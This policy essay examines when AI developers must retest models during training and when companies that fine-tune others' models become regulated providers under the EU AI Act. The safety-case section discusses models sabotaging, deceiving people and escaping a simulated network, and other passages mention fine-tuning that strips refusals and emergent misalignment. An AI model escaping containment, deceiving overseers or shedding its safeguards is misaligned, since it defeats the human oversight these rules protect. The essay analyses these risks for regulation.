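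EU rules do apply during training, but less strictly. A developer must do the full assessment before release, but it can keep earlier tests light and choose when to run them. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could cite this exclusion to argue that it has no duties for an unreleased model. Two European Commission positions count against this argument: that a model's life begins with pre-training, and that a developer may have to notify the Commission before training is complete.

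The Code of Practice also requires developers to report serious incidents throughout a model's life. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. These reports help the authorities respond, but only after the breach has happened.

#### Safety cases for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before continuing a frontier reinforcement-learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies the idea to developing an AI system, including training and fine-tuning.

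In a safety case, a developer has to explain why a test score is good enough in the circumstances. For a training run, those circumstances include the model's tools, its network access and the people or programs watching it. Anthropic's recommendations to the industry describe what such a case could contain when the danger is sabotage by the model itself. At first, the developer can argue mainly that the model isn't capable enough to carry out sabotage. Once that becomes doubtful, the developer needs evidence that it restricts and monitors the model's actions, and that the model doesn't tend to deceive people.

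In a hypothetical training run of 10,000 steps, a developer tests the model every 1,000 steps on exercises in breaking out of a simulated network. The developer argues in its safety case that the model is too weak to escape as long as it succeeds in less than 10% of the exercises. The model succeeds in 3% at step 2,000 but 12% at step 5,000. The argument no longer holds, so the developer must stop the run until it can show that its barriers would contain a model that can sometimes break out, which is much harder than showing that the model is too weak.

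This approach improves on a fixed interval because the developer states in advance what would make the argument fail, but the developer still has to test often enough to notice if it does. A case written at the start for the whole run would depend on forecasts, and the experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that forecasts are least reliable for abilities the training doesn't target, which probably include escaping from a network.

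The idea also has a precedent in the 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which set one threshold for deployment and another for further training. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed this separation in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. A safety case would add a written argument that someone outside the team could check. The choice of reviewer matters a great deal because the people who write the case usually want the run to continue.

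### Cost, delay and outdated tests

Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”* objects that EU requirements were easier to meet when testing what a model could do took little computation or time, which is no longer the case.

The computation needed for automated tests is a weak reason not to repeat them. METR's experiments with GPT-4 used 195 tasks with up to 500,000 tokens each, or 97.5 million tokens at most. By the usual estimate of two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for one round. That is two millionths of the computation in a 10²⁵ FLOP training run, and a thousand rounds would take 0.2%. Longer tasks need more computation, but the greater burdens are the specialist work of building the tests, the fine-tuning needed to bring out a model's best performance, and the weeks all this takes. The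 Code limits these burdens by letting developers reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still valid.

Delay is harder to avoid. If a developer stops a 35-day run for a week of testing, the run takes 20% longer. The developer could instead save a checkpoint and keep training while the testers work, but the model would have trained for another week by the time the results arrived. A sensible compromise is to keep training if the last score was far from the danger level and pause if it was close. The chips can do other work during a pause, which reduces the loss.

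Tests go out of date too. In 2024, Anthropic stopped naming its evaluations in advance because its most accurate ones changed so often. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that this was getting harder to rule out confidently and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Retesting such a model every month with the same tasks would add little information.

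A developer can partly solve this problem by keeping old checkpoints. When it introduces a harder test, it can run that test on both the old and new models to see whether a lower score reflects a weaker model or a harder test. This takes extra work, and it doesn't help if nobody has built a hard enough test yet.

Better methods are also a reason to retest a model that hasn't changed. Mowshowitz argues that no testing team can find every capability that internet users will discover after release, so thresholds have to allow for what the testers missed. The Code of Practice requires signatories to monitor released models. They must also give outside evaluators free access to the most capable public version and the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer than a reference model. If those evaluators find that a new prompting technique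 doubles a model's score, the developer may have to update its assessment.

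## Who must measure when someone else fine-tunes the model?

A developer can retest its own model after each change, but it may never learn what other people do with a downloaded copy. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can make it more capable or remove its safeguards. EU rules hold such a company responsible only for very large changes, which the European Commission measures in compute. Researchers have proposed measuring the change in behaviour or the new risk instead. This would catch more of the dangerous changes but also make more work for small firms.

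### The one-third rule

The AI Act puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", usually the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. A recital mentions that people may fine-tune models "into new models", but the Act doesn't explain when a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the result. The European Commission answered this in its 2025 guidelines. A modifier becomes the provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the Commission uses compute as an indication of such a change:

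training compute of the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the modifier uses a third of a legal threshold instead. That is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk (a third of 10²⁵) and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other general-purpose model (a third of 10²³).

The Commission started from EU product law, under which a product may count as new after major changes to its performance, purpose or type. It expects a modification above the threshold to make a model noticeably different and to use enough new data to matter for copyright. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission also thinks the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change that risk.

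It made the threshold relative because the same fine-tuning data takes more compute on a larger model. By the usual formula, a modifier who updates every parameter reaches the threshold after training on a third as many tokens as the original developer used. If the modifier freezes nearly all the parameters, each token takes two-thirds as much compute, so reaching the threshold takes half as many tokens as the original developer used.

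The Commission concedes that few modifications may meet this criterion now. It describes the rule as mainly forward-looking and says the rule may be revised as the technology and the market develop.

#### What a new provider must do

A modifier that exceeds the threshold has to document its changes, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. These duties cover only the modification, so the modifier doesn't have to describe how the original developer trained the model. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents.

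These duties apply immediately, according to *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*, a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A company that heavily modifies a model released before August 2025 could therefore have to comply before the original developer, which has until August 2027.

It isn't always obvious who has modified a model. Many developers let customers upload data and fine-tune a model through an online service, but don't give them the parameters. The Commission would decide such cases individually and says control of the parameters may be an important factor. If it treats the developer as the modifier, the result still counts as the developer's own model, and the one-third rule doesn't apply.

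### What the draft had proposed

The Commission consulted on a draft in April and May 2025. Orrick compared the draft with the final version and found that, under the draft, a developer's own changes could create a new model. In the final version, the one-third rule applies only to downstream actors.

Two law firms described the draft's threshold differently. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* described it as a third of the original model's compute, "roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs". Wilson Sonsini described it as a third of the compute needed for a model to count as general-purpose, which gives the same number because the draft set that level at 10²² FLOP. But the two readings agree only if the original model was trained with exactly 10²² FLOP. For a model trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 1.3 × 10²⁵ under the first reading and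 3.3 × 10²¹ under the second, almost 4,000 times lower.

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, a legal analysis based on the draft guidelines, Hacker and Holweg also read the one-third threshold as relative to the original model's compute. They describe a second test in the draft, under which a modifier would also have become a provider if its compute, added to the original developer's, first brought the total above 10²⁵ FLOP. For example, a company that adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵, so it would have become a provider under the draft. It would not under the final guidelines, which have no combined test for modifiers, because the added compute is only 22% of the original, below the one-third threshold. Hacker and Holweg had welcomed the combined test because it prevented companies from avoiding the 10²⁵ threshold by splitting the work between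 them.

### The rule in numbers

Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pre-train Llama 3 405B, so another company would have to use about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to become the provider of a modified version. The table compares this with known or estimated amounts of post-training, as if another company had done it on a model of that size. The first two amounts come from Erben and colleagues, who call the figure for supervised fine-tuning an educated guess. The third assumes the same proportion of post-training as in DeepSeek-R1, about 20% of total compute, or 25% of pre-training compute. The last uses a figure that Hacker and Holweg cite for OpenAI's o1, whose post-training may have taken 40% of total compute.

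The costs use Heim and Koessler's optimistic rental price of $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Work done by another company | Compute (FLOP) | Share of original | Chip rental | Above the line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training, as for Tülu 405B | 5 × 10²⁰ | 0.001% | $350 | No |
| Supervised fine-tuning, as for Llama 3 405B | 3.5 × 10²³ | 0.9% | $250,000 | No |
| Post-training in DeepSeek-R1's proportion | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 25% | $6.7 million | No |
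| Post-training in o1's proportion, if 40% of the total | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 67% | $18 million | Yes |

The supervised fine-tuning would have to be 36 times larger to reach the threshold, and the preference training about 25,000 times larger. DeepSeek-R1's post-training turned an ordinary language model into a leading reasoning model, but a company that did proportionally as much post-training on someone else's model would not become its provider. The o1 figure is doubtful, and if o1's reasoning training used less than 10% of its pre-training compute, as Epoch AI estimates, it would also fall below the threshold.

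The Commission's method of counting compute makes the line even harder to reach. The rule uses the same narrow definition of training compute as the 10²³ threshold, so a modifier doesn't count the computation it uses to generate a fine-tuning dataset. A company that spends most of its budget producing and selecting good examples, and little on training, could greatly improve a model and report only a small modification.

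#### When the original figure is secret

The fallback thresholds can have odd effects. If the developer of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP model keeps its training compute secret and outsiders can't estimate it, the threshold drops from 1.3 × 10²⁵ to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that fine-tunes the model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP then becomes a provider only because it doesn't know how much compute the original training used.

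The effect is much larger just below the systemic-risk threshold. For a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the original compute is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the fallback for a model without systemic risk is 3.3 × 10²², about 90 times lower. Fine-tuning on the scale of Llama's, at 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, would be about ten times the fallback but only 4% of the original compute. Customers who fine-tune a model can therefore become regulated providers because its developer didn't disclose the training compute. They can avoid this if the developer publishes the number of parameters and training tokens, which lets them estimate the compute themselves.

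### Measuring the change in behaviour

A regulator could also test the model before and after the modification and compare the results. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to make this comparison directly and an approximation that takes fewer resources.

#### Capability profiles

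In the method they prefer, a tester gives both versions questions of graded difficulty and records the level each reaches in four broad cognitive domains. The distance between the two profiles is the sum of the changes, ignoring their direction:

d = |change in domain 1| + |change in domain 2| + |change in domain 3| + |change in domain 4|

In an invented example, the original model is at level 3 in all four domains and the modified one is at 3.5, 3.0, 2.8 and 4.0. The distance is 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 + 1.0, or 1.7. If the regulator set the cut-off at 1.5, the modified model would count as new.

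Pacchiardi and colleagues chose a sum because it adds up over several modifications, provided later ones don't reverse earlier ones. A company that raises one domain by a full level and later raises another by the same amount has moved the model a distance of 2. If the regulator counted only the largest change in any one domain, the distance would be 1. A sum therefore makes it harder to avoid a threshold by splitting a large change into small ones, as long as the regulator always compares with the original model.

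#### Individual answers

Two models can have the same score and still answer differently. To measure this, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest CAPA, a statistic that Goel and colleagues introduced in 2025. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a model and its modified version each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right, and they give the same answer to 90% of them. By chance, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 of the questions and would choose the same wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3 of them. Their expected agreement is therefore about 65%, and CAPA is (0.90 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.7. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means the models agree no more than two unrelated models would. The regulator would treat the modified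 model as new if the value fell below a chosen level. The full version of CAPA uses the probability each model gives to every option, which an outside tester may not be able to see.

The choice between the methods affects which changes a regulator notices. If fine-tuning greatly improves a model's answers to only the hardest questions, the profile can shift a lot even though most answers stay the same. If it improves only a few specific skills, the profile may hardly move, but comparing answers on tasks that test those skills would show the change.

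Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles because the Act defines general-purpose models by their breadth. Profiles are a sensible way to decide whether a model is new, but a poor way to look for danger. A company could train a model to help with one kind of weapon without changing the profile's four broad averages very much. Fine-tuning that removes refusals might not change them at all, since it affects which requests the model complies with more than what it can do. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a profile of the model's tendencies, but leave that for later work.

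#### Proxies and the missing cut-off

Testing every modified model in this way would be expensive, so they also considered quantities that are easier to record, such as the cost of the modification, the compute it used, the amount and variety of data, and the number of parameters changed. None of these is reliable across techniques, because some fine-tuning methods achieve the same change with much less compute than others. Removing a skill or piece of knowledge is also much easier than adding one.

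They therefore propose experiments on one technique at a time. Researchers would apply it to several models at different strengths, measure how much each model's profile changed, and check whether the proxy predicted the change. For example, they could store the parameters of several models at 8, 6 and 4 bits of precision and measure how much ability each model loses. If the proxy worked, the regulator could convert a cut-off for behaviour into one for the proxy.

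Pacchiardi and colleagues didn't run these experiments or set a numerical cut-off for any of their measures. They leave that choice to policymakers, writing that "there is no objective and meaningful choice" of the point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one. The Commission chose one-third, but it supports that figure only with an expectation that such a modification will change a model significantly. The proposed experiments could test that expectation.

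### Adding a check on consequences

Hacker and Holweg would keep the compute threshold but add a second way to become a provider. Before using a modified model, a company would carry out "consequence scanning", a structured review of how the change could harm users and other people. They take it from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, likelihood and ease of detection. If the scan showed a major new risk, the company would become a provider however little compute it had used.

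| Change to a model | Above the compute line? | Provider under Hacker and Holweg's test? |
|---|---|---|
| Brief fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data | No | Generally not |
| Brief fine-tuning on hate speech | No | Yes |
| Altering parameters to remove refusals | Usually not | Yes, in most cases |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Only if very large | Generally yes, unless tests show that the risks are stable |
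| Letting the model search a nuclear agency's files | No, since it involves no training | Possibly |

The test covers changes that both the one-third rule and the behavioural framework leave out. Tools, instructions and document search don't alter the model's parameters, so Pacchiardi and colleagues treat them as changes to the surrounding system. Hacker and Holweg would include them if the risk were great enough, but they expect this to be rare.

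However, the company carrying out the scan has an interest in finding nothing, and a scan can reveal only problems that someone thinks of. Hacker and Holweg justify their test partly by pointing to "emergent misalignment", in which even a little fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour significantly and unexpectedly. A review on paper is unlikely to predict such a change, so the company would have to test the model to find it.

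#### Sharing the tests

Their plan for "federated compliance" does include such tests. The original developer tests the unmodified model on standard benchmarks and publishes the results. The modifier repeats the same tests on its own version, examines any differences, and adds tests for its particular use. Suppose a company builds a chatbot that decides who can buy car insurance, and the chatbot discriminates against some customers. If the original model also discriminates, the original developer is responsible. If only the modified version does, the fault probably lies in the company's fine-tuning data.

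This comparison is possible only if the unmodified model is still available, so Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository of reference copies. If a developer didn't deposit one, a court would presume that the original model was at fault until the developer showed otherwise, though this presumption would require a new law.

They also want intermediate options between full provider duties and none. A company that makes a substantial modification would have to assess the risks before release, in proportion to the change. One that makes a minor modification would only have to scan for consequences and keep records. Small firms could use templates and established codes of conduct but would still be liable for harm under ordinary civil law.

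### Small firms and cheap changes

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have set a fixed fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations instead of a fraction of the original model's training compute. For an original model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the bill's general threshold, that is close to the European threshold of one third, or 3.3 × 10²⁵. But for one trained with 10²⁷ operations, the European threshold would be 3.3 × 10²⁶, eleven times California's.

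SB 1047 would have kept the original developer responsible for models fine-tuned below the bill's threshold, requiring it to take reasonable care to prevent those modified versions from causing catastrophic harm.

Both thresholds exempt almost every small firm. At the rental price used above, a company would have to spend about $9 million on computing to cross the European threshold for a model trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Without such a threshold, a clinic that fine-tuned a model on its own letters might have to assess whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Few clinics could do that competently, and thousands of poor assessments would give the regulator little useful information.

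But the danger of a change depends little on its cost. The computing for Tülu's preference training cost a few hundred dollars, by the estimate in the table, yet Erben and colleagues warn that such training can strengthen abilities relevant to systemic risk. Removing a model's refusals can also be cheap, and the result may be far more dangerous than that of a $10 million project to improve its legal writing. Lowering the compute threshold would cover more harmless projects before it reached the cheapest harmful ones.

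The Commission calls its threshold "indicative", so it could argue that a smaller modification with serious effects also makes the modifier a provider. But the guidelines don't explain how the Commission would identify such a modification, and the modifier has no duty to report one.

Requiring a modifier to repeat existing tests would burden it less than requiring a full risk assessment. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one round of METR's agent tasks would cost about $14 of chip time at the same price, or $140 if the chips ran ten times less efficiently than in training. Getting the tests and interpreting the results would be harder than paying for the chips, especially for biological weapons, where the questions may be sensitive. The original developer already has tests and staff for this, so it could offer testing as a service to companies that modify its models.

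Such a service would help honest firms, but it wouldn't stop someone who wanted a dangerous model, because that person wouldn't ask for the test. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), Williams, Schuett and Anderljung note that downstream developers are so numerous and varied that regulating them directly would be difficult and could harm innovation. They expect lawmakers will need to require original developers to reduce the risks of later modification, for example by restricting which changes people can make. They would consider directly regulating downstream developers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

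### Can the original developer test in advance?

The Commission's reasoning depends partly on this question. If the original developer can't reasonably foresee the effects of a modification above the threshold, this implies that it can foresee the effects of smaller ones and include them in its own risk assessment.

Pacchiardi and colleagues considered borrowing the AI Act's rule for high-risk systems that a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider planned for it in the first assessment. For a general-purpose model, the developer would have to show that a given amount of fine-tuning could change its behaviour only to a limited extent. They know of no technique that can do this and don't expect one soon, because the effects of further training depend on data the developer hasn't seen.

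A developer can still try the most worrying modifications itself, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss, but the result holds only for the budget assumed in the test. Suppose the developer of a 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP model tests it against an attacker with $1 million of computing. At the earlier price, that buys about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 4% of the original compute. A company that fine-tuned the model with 10²⁵ FLOP would go well beyond what the developer tested but stay below the one-third line, and neither company would have tested a change of that size.

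A regulator could close this gap by requiring the original developer to publish the largest modification its tests cover, and making anyone who exceeds that limit responsible for new tests. The threshold for retesting would then depend on evidence about the model instead of a fixed fraction. A low limit would put off customers who want to adapt the model, so the developer would have a reason to test thoroughly, but also to exaggerate. Someone independent would therefore have to check the limit.

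Even then, a modifier could stay within the published amount and use data that the developer hadn't thought of. With a hosted model, the developer can inspect the data, test the fine-tuned version and refuse to run it. Once people have downloaded the parameters, the developer can't do any of this, so its tests before release have to cover much more.
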